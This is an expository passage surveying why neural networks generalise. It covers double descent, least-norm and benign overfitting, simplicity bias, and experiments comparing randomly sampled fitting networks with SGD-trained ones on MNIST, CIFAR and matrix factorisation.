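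They trained a small network on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales the gradient using correlations between weights. The network trained with Shampoo forgot the earlier versions least, and its features had the lowest effective rank. They suggest that compact features leave more room for later tasks. Without its running averages, Shampoo is also spectral descent, but it produced features of lower rank than SGD did, the opposite of what Ruan and colleagues found for Muon in the vision transformer. The norm behind an optimiser is evidently not enough to predict the rank of the features a network learns with it.

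Different solutions can generalise equally well. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast how much the prices of large US stocks would vary from day to day. Most differences in average test error were not statistically significant. They then compared pairs of networks trained with different optimisers from the same starting weights, on the same examples in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two networks' predictions differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those from repeated runs of either optimiser alone. As a share of the typical forecast error, the predictions differed by 5% to 17%, while the sizes of the networks' errors differed by less than 0.7%.

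On this task, networks trained with different optimisers clearly learn different functions, but their test errors are almost the same. Simple linear models did about as well as the networks, so the data may contain too little predictable structure for one learned function to do much better than another.

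## Parameter count: why larger models can overfit less

Adding parameters to a model changes the set of solutions that fit the training data, from which the optimiser selects one. Textbooks used to teach that a model with too few parameters misses real patterns and one with too many also fits the noise, so test error is lowest at some intermediate number of parameters and keeps rising beyond it.

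### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that test error can fall again once a model has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits with a two-layer network whose first layer kept its random starting weights, which makes training a linear regression on random features. When many sets of output weights fitted the data, they chose the set with the smallest l2 norm. As they added features, test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit every example and was useless as a classifier. With more features the error fell again, to below its lowest value before the peak, a pattern they named double descent. A kernel model, which corresponds to infinitely many features, had the lowest test error.

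They saw a similar curve when they trained both layers by SGD on 4,000 digits. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters (50 hidden units), which is one parameter for each of the ten outputs on each example.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended this to modern architectures. They trained ResNet-18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. When 15% of the labels were wrong, test error peaked at the width where the networks could only just fit the training set. With correct labels, test error plateaued on CIFAR-10 but still peaked on CIFAR-100.

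"Deep Double Descent" defines effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. Test error peaks when this number is close to the size of the training set. Wrong labels and data augmentation make the data harder to fit, so they move the peak to larger networks. Longer training lets a network fit more examples, so a single large network can pass through the peak as it trains, with its test error falling, rising and falling again.

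More data also moves the peak to larger networks, so it can make a given network worse. Some transformers trained to translate German into English had a higher test loss with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. The hypothesis is still informal, since Nakkiran and colleagues have no principled way to choose how low the training error must be or to predict how wide the bad region is.

### Huge weights at the threshold

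Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Give the two-weight example a second training example, so that there are as many examples as weights. Suppose the true rule is x1 + 2·x2 and the second input is (1, 2.01). Its target should be 5.02, but an error of 0.1 makes it 5.12. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

0.01·w2 = 0.12

The only solution is (−19, 12), with a norm of 22.5. For the new input (2, 1) it predicts −26 instead of 4.

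The prediction is bad because the training inputs barely differ in one direction, the targets contain an error, and the new input differs from the training inputs in that same direction. Without the error, the solution would be (1, 2), and for the input (1, 2) even the bad solution correctly predicts 5. In general, if the data matrix has a singular value s in some direction, an error of size e in the targets along that direction adds e/s to the weights. When the numbers of examples and features are nearly equal, at least one singular value is usually close to zero. ICLR's *Double Descent Demystified* shows the resulting spike in test loss for ordinary linear regression on three real datasets, including one of California house prices.

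### Smaller weights from more features

Extra features allow smaller weights. With only the original training example, adding a third feature of value 1 makes the input (1, 2, 1). The least-norm solution is 5/6 of this vector, and its norm is 5/√6, or about 2.04. With two weights, the least norm was 5/√5, or about 2.24. Adding a feature never increases the least norm, because every old solution still fits if the new weight is zero.

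The gain is much larger near the threshold. We can add a third feature, unrelated to the true rule, to the two nearly identical examples from earlier. It is 1 for the first example and −1 for the second. The least-norm solution becomes (1.01, 2.02, −0.05), and its norm falls from 22.5 to 2.26. For the input (2, 1, 0), it predicts 4.04. The third feature distinguishes the two examples, so a small weight on it is enough to fit the error.

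But (−19, 12, 0) still fits the data. Gradient descent from zero doesn't reach it because, in linear regression, it converges to the least-norm solution. If training started at (−19, 12, 0), it would stay there. The third parameter makes a better solution available, but whether training finds it depends on the optimiser and the starting point.

For independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, there is an exact formula for the average harm. With n examples, d features and noise of variance σ² in the targets, the noise adds

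σ²·d/(n − d − 1) when d < n − 1, and σ²·n/(d − n − 1) when d > n + 1

to the test error. The table takes n = 100 and σ² = 1. Its last column gives the share of the true weights' squared length that lies outside the span of the data, which gradient descent from zero therefore cannot recover.

| Features | Error added by noise | Share of the rule lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0% |
| 90 | 10 | 0% |
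| 98 | 98 | 0% |
| 102 | 100 | 2% |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

The same formula shows how more data can hurt. With 100 features, going from 50 examples to 98 raises the error added by noise from about 1 to 98.

Past the peak in test error, the noise becomes harmless, but the fitted model also no longer captures the true rule, because it spreads its weights over thousands of equally strong features. This setup therefore explains the peak and the fall after it, but not why very large models predict well. They can do so only if the small-norm solution resembles the true rule.

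In Belkin and colleagues' experiments, the norm of the solutions was highest at the interpolation threshold and apparently fell, along with the test error, as they added features. In a smaller illustration, they fitted ten points with random ReLU features. Increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the norm from about 695 to about 159, on the same scale, and the curve, which had been jagged, looked smooth.

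They also prove a bound for targets without noise. If the true rule h* has a finite norm in the kernel's function space, then with high probability any function h that fits the data differs from it by at most

A·e^(−B·(n/log n)^(1/d))·(‖h*‖ + ‖h‖)

where d is the input dimension and A and B are constants. The least-norm fit has the smallest bound. This supports the preference for small norms in low dimensions, but MNIST images have 784 pixels, and (n/log n)^(1/784) rises only from 1.009 to 1.014 as n goes from 10,000 to a million. For data like these, the evidence is the experiment and not the theorem.

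### When fitting noise does little harm

A model can sometimes fit every noisy target and still predict almost as well as possible. This is usually called benign overfitting, and it requires inputs that vary a lot in a few directions and very little in a great many others.

Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in k strong directions, which carry the rule, and a small variance ε in each of m weak ones. Let r be the list of errors that the strong weights leave on the n training examples. If m is much larger than n, the weak parts of different examples are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about mε. The smallest weak weights that fit r therefore have a squared norm of about ‖r‖²/(mε). The least-norm solution minimises this plus the squared norm of the strong weights, which is the same as minimising

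‖r‖² + mε·‖w_strong‖²

This is ridge regression on the strong directions, with an l2 penalty of strength mε. The weak directions act as a regulariser and fit the remaining errors. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call such a solution "simple-plus-spiky", with a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise.

The spikes do little harm because a new input is almost perpendicular to each training example in the weak directions. Noise then adds about

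σ²·(k/n + n/m)

to the test error. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, that is 2% of the noise variance. If ε is 0.0001, the penalty mε is 10, which shrinks the strong weights by only 1%.

Each condition matters. With 2,000 weak directions instead of 100,000, the weak parts of different examples overlap, and noise adds error about equal to its variance. With 100,000 weak directions but ε = 0.1, the penalty is 10,000 and shrinks the strong weights by about 91%.

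Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler proved in 2020 that similar conditions determine the general case. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs. The total variance must be small compared with n·λ₁. After the k largest variances are set aside, for some k much smaller than n, the effective number of remaining directions, (Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ)²/Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ², must be much larger than n.

Many plausible spectra fail this test. If λᵢ falls as i^(−α) with α above 1, there is never a large enough group of similarly weak directions, and noise adds about (α − 1)·σ² however many examples there are, which for α = 2 equals the noise variance. Overfitting in Zhang and colleagues' image networks also seems to fall between harmless and disastrous, and so is only loosely "benign", because their test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

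### Removing the peak with a penalty

An explicit penalty can prevent the peak. In the example with two nearly identical inputs and two weights, adding 0.01·‖w‖² to the sum of squared errors changes the solution from (−19, 12) to (0.99, 2.03), which predicts 4.00 for (2, 1). The new solution misses each of the two training targets by about 0.05.

The best strength for the penalty depends on the noise and the true weights, so in practice one would have to estimate it, for instance by testing several values on held-out data. In the setting of the table, if the true weights have length 1, the best penalty is d·‖w‖². The test error above the noise level is then about 0.41 with 50 features, 0.62 with 100, 0.78 with 200 and 0.95 with 1,000. The error no longer peaks, and larger models no longer have any advantage, since the extra features in this setting carry no new information.

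For neural networks, the evidence is similar but less consistent. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of Nakkiran and colleagues' work, describes the peak as occurring "when not using early stopping or regularization". Stopping at the best point in training removed the peak in many of their experiments, but not for ResNets on CIFAR-100 with correct labels. A convolutional network trained with weight decay on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels still had a peak, so adding a penalty does not always remove it. Belkin and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked double descent for so long partly because they routinely used regularisation and early stopping.

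### Soft preferences and their critics

Wilson argues that none of this is unique to deep learning or needs a new theory. One can let a model represent almost anything, rather than restricting it, and give it a soft preference that ranks the solutions that fit the data without excluding any. His main example is a polynomial with a heavier penalty on its higher-order terms.

Suppose the polynomial w1·x + w2·x² + … is fitted to one point, x = 1 with target 1, and the true rule is y = x. With ten terms, the minimum-l2-norm solution sets every coefficient to 0.1 and predicts 204.6 at x = 2, where the right answer is 2. With twenty terms, it predicts more than 100,000. Multiplying the penalty on the square of coefficient j by 10^j changes the first coefficient to 0.9 and the prediction to 2.25, whether there are ten terms or a million. In this example, extra parameters make the prediction far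 worse under the plain l2 norm, even though the norm of the solution falls as they are added, but are harmless under the graded penalty.

Wilson adds that physicists described double descent as early as 1989, and that a Gaussian process, which is equivalent to linear regression on infinitely many features, reproduces the results on CIFAR-10 with some labels wrong. The compression bound from the first section also covers such cases.

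Wilson argues that larger networks do better because they can fit more and because, after training, they often compress to a smaller size than smaller networks do. As evidence he cites the effective dimensionality of the Hessian, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), which counts the eigenvalues that are large compared with a constant α. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, this quantity rose with width until the networks could fit the data, then fell together with the test loss. Like other measures of flatness, it can change when the layers are rescaled. Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks compress more, but thinks the answer lies mostly in the volume of good solutions rather than in the optimiser.

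In the most direct reply, a philosophy paper titled *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to inferring that a model will predict well because it is simple. Classical uniform convergence bounds hold for any small class of models, without assuming that the world is simple. The newer accounts instead prefer simple individual models. Which models count as simple then depends on the language used to describe them, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that links this kind of simplicity to generalisation.

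Wilson's compression bound appears to guarantee low error without assumptions about the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the guarantee is strong only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the data. Once someone has trained a network and compressed it to a small file, the bound guarantees low error without any further assumption about how simple the world is. But it doesn't explain why a network trained on photographs of cats and ships can be compressed that much. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention one possible reason, that the way people collect and organise data may itself create simple patterns in it.

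The two sides agree that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. The family sin(αx) has a single parameter, yet it can produce any pattern of two labels on any number of suitably chosen points. Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite work by Curth and others, who found that for several methods, including trees and linear regression, the second descent disappears and the curve returns to the traditional U shape when one plots test error against an effective number of parameters. That analysis did not cover deep networks.

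### Large language models

Most of this section is about models that fit their training data exactly, but large language models generally do not fit their pretraining data that closely. Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 38 per parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) has about a trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or 15 per parameter.

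Comparing these two counts is only a rough test of whether a model can interpolate. By Belkin and colleagues' rule of one parameter per output per example, fitting ImageNet would take about a billion parameters, yet Zhang and colleagues' Inception network fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with far fewer. Storage capacity sets a firmer limit. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 can store about 0.4 bits per training token, far too little to record ordinary text exactly, even with good compression.

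One would therefore not expect an interpolation peak in pretraining. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how language models' loss changes with size. Larger models do better in pretraining because they can represent more of the patterns in the text. Wilson accepts that many language models are not overparameterised, but argues that a preference for compressible solutions still matters for them. He cites evidence that larger language models generate simpler sequences, as well as compression bounds that give meaningful guarantees for models with billions of parameters.

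The situation changes when data are scarce. Nakkiran and colleagues' translation transformers had a peak in test loss when trained on 160,000 sentences, even without added label noise. Fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters on a few thousand examples is a more extreme case, because a vast number of weight settings can fit so few examples. To the extent that the model then behaves like a linear one, gradient descent picks the fitting solution closest to the pretrained weights. The relevant norm is then the size of the change from those weights, and generalisation depends on how useful pretraining has already made them.

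## Generalisation without gradient descent: sampling random networks that fit

If Wilson is right that most weight settings that fit the data also generalise well, almost any training method would end at one that does. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this idea experimentally in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that a network's bias may come from "good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes" (quoted by Scherlis and Belrose, 2025, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*). If the hypothesis is right, generalisation comes mostly from the architecture, and the biases of gradient descent are secondary.

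### Drawing weights until they fit

The experiment replaces training with guess and check. The experimenter draws every weight at random from a fixed distribution, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise draws again. This procedure has no gradient, step size or optimisation path. The networks kept are a random sample of all those that fit the training data, so their average test error measures how well a typical one predicts.

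Volume here means the combined volume of all fitting solutions with a given test error. Fan and colleagues measured flatness around one solution at a time. They point out that many small regions can add up to a large volume, so their finding that the best solutions are sharp does not refute the volume hypothesis.

In the two-weight example, suppose we draw w1 and w2 independently from a standard Gaussian and keep only the pairs for which w1 + 2·w2 is extremely close to 5. These pairs scatter along the line of solutions around (1, 2), with a standard deviation of 1. Their predictions for the new input (2, 1) average 4, which is what gradient descent from zero always predicts. But the sampled predictions vary, with a standard deviation of 1.34, because the data don't determine where on the line a pair falls.

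The outcome changes with the diagonal network, in which wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². If all the uᵢ and vᵢ are Gaussian with variance 1, each effective weight is twice the product of two independent Gaussians with variance 1, and such products are often close to zero. Among the solutions that fit, the density is now about two and a half times as high at (0.1, 2.45) as at (1, 2), and it rises without limit near the sparse solution (0, 2.5). There is a weaker concentration near (5, 0). The architecture therefore favours sparse weights even without gradient descent.

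### Random weights and simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function. P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f.

Guess and check can generalise only because some functions are more probable than others. If P(f) were the same for every possible function, guess and check would do no better than chance on a new input, because for every function that fits the training data and puts the input in one class, another fits equally well and puts it in the other.

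Even a single unit with random weights computes some functions more often than others. Let its output be the sign of w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, where x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1, and w1, w2 and b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. There are 16 possible functions, one for each way to label the four inputs (x1, x2). The two constant functions and the four that copy or reverse x1 or x2 each have probability 1/12. The eight that give one input a different label from the other three each have probability 1/16. The two that test whether x1 equals x2 never occur, because a single unit cannot compute them.

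Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that in deep networks the probability falls roughly exponentially with complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the length in bits of a short description of f, and a and b do not depend on f. The formula holds because the architecture takes few bits to describe and, given the architecture, one can list the functions it produces in order of probability. A very probable function then needs only a short code to identify it, so it must be simple. But the formula is only an upper limit, and a map that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. The evidence that real networks are strongly biased therefore comes from sampling them.

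*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) recounts a finding by Teney and colleagues that random networks compute functions of a characteristic complexity, often a low one, before any training. This complexity depends on the architecture, so random weights do not produce simple functions in every network.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ordinary training favours the same functions as random sampling does. For each function f that fits a training set, it compared the probability that SGD, or a variant of it, ends at f with the probability that a random network computes f, given that the network fits the training set. Across a series of standard networks and datasets, the two probabilities were strongly correlated, and in both cases a tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability. The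 paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of bias, though it allows that the optimiser may have smaller effects.

Two things weaken this conclusion. The estimates of the random-sampling probabilities rely on an approximation that requires infinitely wide networks, as Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. A strong correlation is also compatible with a consistent advantage for SGD. If SGD shifted some probability from every poor function to a slightly better one, the two sets of probabilities could still be strongly correlated.

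A more direct test is to weaken the architecture's bias and measure the effect on test error. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) did this by moving networks towards a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. According to Pakman and colleagues, the preference for simple functions weakened and generalisation worsened, as one would expect if the preference matters.

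A preference for simple functions helps only when the true function is simple. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not an explanation in its own right. Generalisation depends on data outside the training set, so nobody can tell from the architecture and training data alone whether the solutions that generalise well occupy more volume. Researchers can, however, measure which functions random weights tend to produce.

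### A small network inside a large one

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that guess and check generalises if a much smaller network can compute the true labels.

Let p be the probability that one random draw computes exactly the true function. Guess and check then stops after about 1/p draws or fewer. The draws don't depend on the training data, so the procedure amounts to choosing from a list of about 1/p functions written down in advance. A function with a test error of at least ε fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). The chance that any such function on the list fits is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p. Made precise, this argument guarantees a test error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

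N > (log(1/p) + 3·log(2/δ))/ε

As in the compression bound from the first section, the penalty for a function is the logarithm of its prior probability. We still need to show that p is not too small in a large network.

For this, Buzaglo and colleagues count. Suppose each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. The true function comes from a teacher, a network with d₀ inputs and k hidden units, and the large network has K hidden units and no bias terms. The large network computes the same function if k of its units copy the teacher's and all the others have an output weight of zero. The input weights of those other units can then take any values. The condition fixes only d₀·k + K weights, so

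p ≥ Q^(−(d₀·k + K))

With 100 inputs, 10 hidden units in the teacher, 1,000 in the large network and four values per weight, the condition fixes 2,000 of the 101,000 weights. About 28,000 examples then guarantee a test error below 10% with 95% confidence. A bound based on the number of possible settings of all the large network's weights would require about 1.4 million examples.

In deeper networks, the units that copy the teacher must also ignore the spare units in the layer below. This requires many more zeros, and the number of examples needed grows with the product of the two networks' widths. The requirement is much milder if each unit has its own scale factor, as it does with batch normalisation, because setting that one factor to zero switches the unit off. If layer l has width d*ₗ in the teacher and dₗ in the large network, then

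log(1/p) ≤ Σ (d*ₗ·d*ₗ₋₁ + 2·dₗ)·log Q

The large network's width now adds only a linear term to the number of training examples needed. Random sampling therefore adapts to the teacher's size, even though it isn't designed to find small networks.

Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for a convolutional version of the bound to account for ImageNet results. For a ResNet-50 with 25% test error and 2-bit weights, the teacher could have only 5% of the channels in each layer, or about 159,000 parameters in total. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists, and finding it by training could be very hard because narrow networks are harder to optimise.

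The theorem therefore moves part of the puzzle from training to the data, where the question is why a small network should be able to label photographs. The theorem is also consistent with the random-label experiments, because any teacher that reproduces 50,000 random labels is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The counting argument fails for continuous weights because a random real number has zero probability of being exactly zero. Buzaglo and colleagues extended their result to continuous weights only for networks with one hidden layer whose training inputs keep a minimum angle from the boundaries at which the teacher's units change state. For Gaussian inputs, they found that this angle is close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound is no better than the one for discrete weights.

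Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, remove the restriction on depth. They draw weights uniformly from all the settings between −M and M that fit the data, and prove that with high probability the error is at most of order

w·d·W·D/n

- W and D are the width and depth of the large network whose weights are drawn at random.
- w and d are the width and depth of a small network that approximates the true function closely everywhere.
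- n is the number of training examples.

The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. Error is the share of new inputs for which the network's output differs from the true value by more than a small tolerance τ. The small network must be accurate to within τ/2.

The proof builds deep lifts, Madhow and Wang's term for large networks that behave almost exactly like the small one. They first pad the small network with extra layers until it has depth D. In each layer of the large network, w units then imitate the small network, with weights that may differ slightly from the originals. The remaining units have strongly negative biases and very small weights from the imitating units, so their ReLUs always output zero. Every weight leading out of these remaining units can take any value from −M to M. The set of such networks has positive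 volume because no weight has to take an exact value.

About w·W weights are restricted in each layer, or w·W·D in total. If each must lie in an interval covering at least 1/q of its range, deep lifts occupy at least a share q^(−wWD) of the weight space. A network with error t fits all n examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so bad networks that fit occupy less volume than the lifts once t·n exceeds w·W·D·log q. The small network's depth d affects q because a slight change to an early weight can grow at every later layer. In the worst case, the permitted interval shrinks exponentially with d.

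For a small network with w = 5 and d = 3 and a large one with W = 100 and D = 10, the product w·d·W·D is 15,000. The VC dimension of the large network grows roughly as W²·D², which is a million here. With a million examples, the new rate gives an error of about 1.5%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while a bound based on the VC dimension would give no guarantee.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to alter up to m of the n training labels. The sampled network must fit the wrong labels too, yet its error relative to the true function is at most of order

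W·d·(w·D + m)/n

The proof adds a memorising part to the small network. This part produces a narrow spike at each mislabelled input and outputs zero at all the other training inputs. Each layer handles about m/D of the mislabelled inputs, so a deep network needs little extra width. The combined network is still fairly small and fits every label, so the volume argument applies to it. The sampled network need not contain a memorising part.

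If the number of wrong labels grows slowly compared with n, the error still goes to zero. If a constant share ε of the labels is wrong and the network is much wider than the small one, the theorem only bounds the error to order W·ε. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 50, this bound is 50% before constants and logarithms are included. The theorem shows that interpolating some noise need not ruin a typical solution, but it guarantees little for wide networks trained on noisy data.

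### Guess and check on images

These theorems assume that a small network can compute the true function. Chiang and colleagues instead tried guess and check on real images. They used a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights to separate two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, given between 2 and 32 training images. According to Chiang's slides, they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. They also found weights that fit the training images perfectly but misclassify all 10,000 test images.

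Chiang and colleagues compared networks found by guess and check with networks trained by SGD, all of which had zero training error. They rescaled each layer's weights to a standard norm, then grouped the networks by training loss. Within each range of loss, the two methods gave similar test accuracy. Accuracy also rose with width and with lower loss. Without the grouping, SGD did much better, because most of the networks found by guess and check had a higher loss.

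Guessing becomes too slow with more images and more classes. A random labelling of 32 images in two classes is right about once in four billion tries. Chiang and colleagues therefore switched to other gradient-free methods, such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. These also reached test accuracy similar to SGD's. But they improve the weights step by step, so they may have biases of their own, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

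Peleg and Hein repeated the central comparison and found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method and distribution of the random weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check, uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
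| SGD, standard (Kaiming) starting weights | 96.3% |

Guess and check doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network never changes which class scores highest. SGD does, because starting weights as large as those Chiang and colleagues used make the outputs so large that the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the network fits the images. Training then effectively stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of the images. With smaller starting weights, SGD continues past this point and the margin grows.

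Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks they had found by guessing at the standard scale. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, to about the level of ordinary SGD. So the networks that SGD reaches are much more accurate on test data than typical fitting networks, and they must occupy a small share of the fitting volume. Typical fitting networks are still far more accurate than chance, which is 50% here.

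### Width and depth on small training sets

Chiang and colleagues' original comparison across widths had a separate problem in how it normalised losses. They divided a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). This product is a loose upper limit on how fast the output can change with the input, and it becomes looser as the rank of the weight matrices grows. The normalised losses may therefore not be comparable between narrow and wide networks.

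Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope they found at any training or test image. With this normalisation, the accuracy of guess and check at a fixed normalised loss fell as width increased, whereas it rose with the original normalisation. They therefore based their main conclusions on the average test accuracy of all networks that fit the training data, which needs no normalisation.

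They measured this for LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wider networks trained by SGD were more accurate and had larger margins. Width hardly changed the accuracy of guess and check, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. It also hardly changed the probability that a random draw fits the training images. So in these experiments, the benefit of width came from SGD and not from a change in the typical solution.

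Extra layers, by contrast, made guess and check less accurate, while SGD's accuracy fell or stayed the same. Random deep networks also fitted the training images less often than random shallow ones. Because both methods followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the drop in accuracy to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and they expect that with enough data deeper networks would do better under guess and check too.

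These results come from tasks with two classes and at most 32 training images, which limits how far they extend. Even the narrowest network could represent a much better classifier, since SGD found one when given 400 training images. But with 32 or fewer, a typical network that fits the data may do badly simply because so few labels leave most of the function undetermined.

### Counting solutions on larger training sets

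Pakman and colleagues handled up to 600 training images by estimating the number of networks at each accuracy instead of drawing random networks until one fit. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. The algorithm changes a few weights at a time in a random walk and estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk is less likely to move to combinations with high estimates, and each visit raises the estimate for the combination visited. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are nearly proportional to the true counts. The longest run took nearly four weeks.

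The task was now to distinguish all ten classes of MNIST or of Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The table gives test accuracy for the basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. The second column gives the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training set.

| Data | Most common among fitting networks | Full-batch gradient training | Mini-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|
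| MNIST, 30 images | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, 300 images | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST, 600 images | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 images | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 images | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 images | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The advantage of gradient training shrank as the training set grew, and the networks that fit the training data clustered more tightly around their most common accuracy. Wider and deeper versions mostly behaved the same way. One exception was the deeper network on MNIST, where the advantage of full-batch training rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600.

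The trend is less clear when the errors are compared as a ratio. On MNIST, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The gap on MNIST therefore shrank partly because both methods had less room to improve. Gradient training is also less natural for networks with two-valued weights than for ordinary networks, so the comparison may not carry over to continuous weights.

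Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied continuous weights with larger training sets. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, they adapted simulations of molecular motion to estimate the volume of weights at each training loss and test performance. On four tasks, the solutions with the most volume at low training loss matched or beat those found by SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one case disappeared once the network was wide enough. Pakman and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set explains why these results differ from Peleg and Hein's. Pakman and colleagues' experiments support this up to 600 images, but do not show typical solutions matching those found by gradient training.

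### Wide and deep matrix factorisations

Matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a matrix from partial measurements using a product of random layers, allows exact statements about width and depth. Madhow and Wang cite Alexander and colleagues (2025) for showing that gradient methods can beat random sampling on this task. Alexander and colleagues prove that random sampling, or guess and check, falls to chance level as the layers widen but succeeds as the number of layers grows.

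To see why width hurts, write the matrix as a product of two layers with k hidden units, scaled so that its size stays fixed:

Wᵢⱼ = (1/√k)·Σ uᵢᵣ·vᵣⱼ

The sum runs over the hidden units r, and all the u and v are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Different entries of W are uncorrelated, and by the central limit theorem they become jointly Gaussian as k grows. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so in the limit, knowing that some entries fit the data gives no information about the others.

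Suppose three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known to be 1, and the true matrix has rank one, so the missing entry is also 1. With a single hidden unit, every product has rank one, so any draw that fits the three known entries also gets the fourth right. With infinitely many units, the missing entry is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the known entries are, so fitting them doesn't make the right value any more likely. The missing entry falls within 0.1 of the right value about 5% of the time. Gradient descent from small starting weights avoids this failure on such problems because it tends towards low-rank solutions.

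Depth helps because a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one. Each layer stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply. For 2 × 2 layers with independent Gaussian entries, the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger typically halves with every layer. After 12 layers it is about 1/4,000. In the example, a draw that fits the three known entries would then typically put the missing entry within about 0.001 of 1.

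Alexander and colleagues also ran experiments with 5 × 5 matrices, and guess and check again got worse with width and better with depth. At this size, the product of the layers approaches rank one more slowly. For square Gaussian layers, the ratio of the product's second singular value to its first typically falls by about 13% per layer, so it takes about 50 layers to reach 0.001.

Both theorems describe limits. The width theorem keeps the number of measurements fixed while the width goes to infinity. The argument for depth assumes a true matrix of rank one, enough measurements to distinguish it from other rank-one matrices, and a rescaling that stops the product from vanishing or exploding. If the true matrix had rank two, the tendency towards rank one would make it harder to recover.

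### Why the results on width and depth differ

Extra layers change which functions random weights tend to produce, so whether depth helps depends on the function to be learned. Depth helps in matrix factorisation because it makes low-rank matrices more likely and the true matrix has low rank. In image tasks, Peleg and Hein found that deeper random networks fitted the training labels less often, and they interpret this as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions. But Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, estimated volumes for small fully connected networks trained to separate the arms of a spiral, and found that the typical fitting network became more accurate with depth. In Pakman and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the deeper network's typical accuracy was 3.9 points above the basic network's with 300 images and 2.1 points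 below it with 600.

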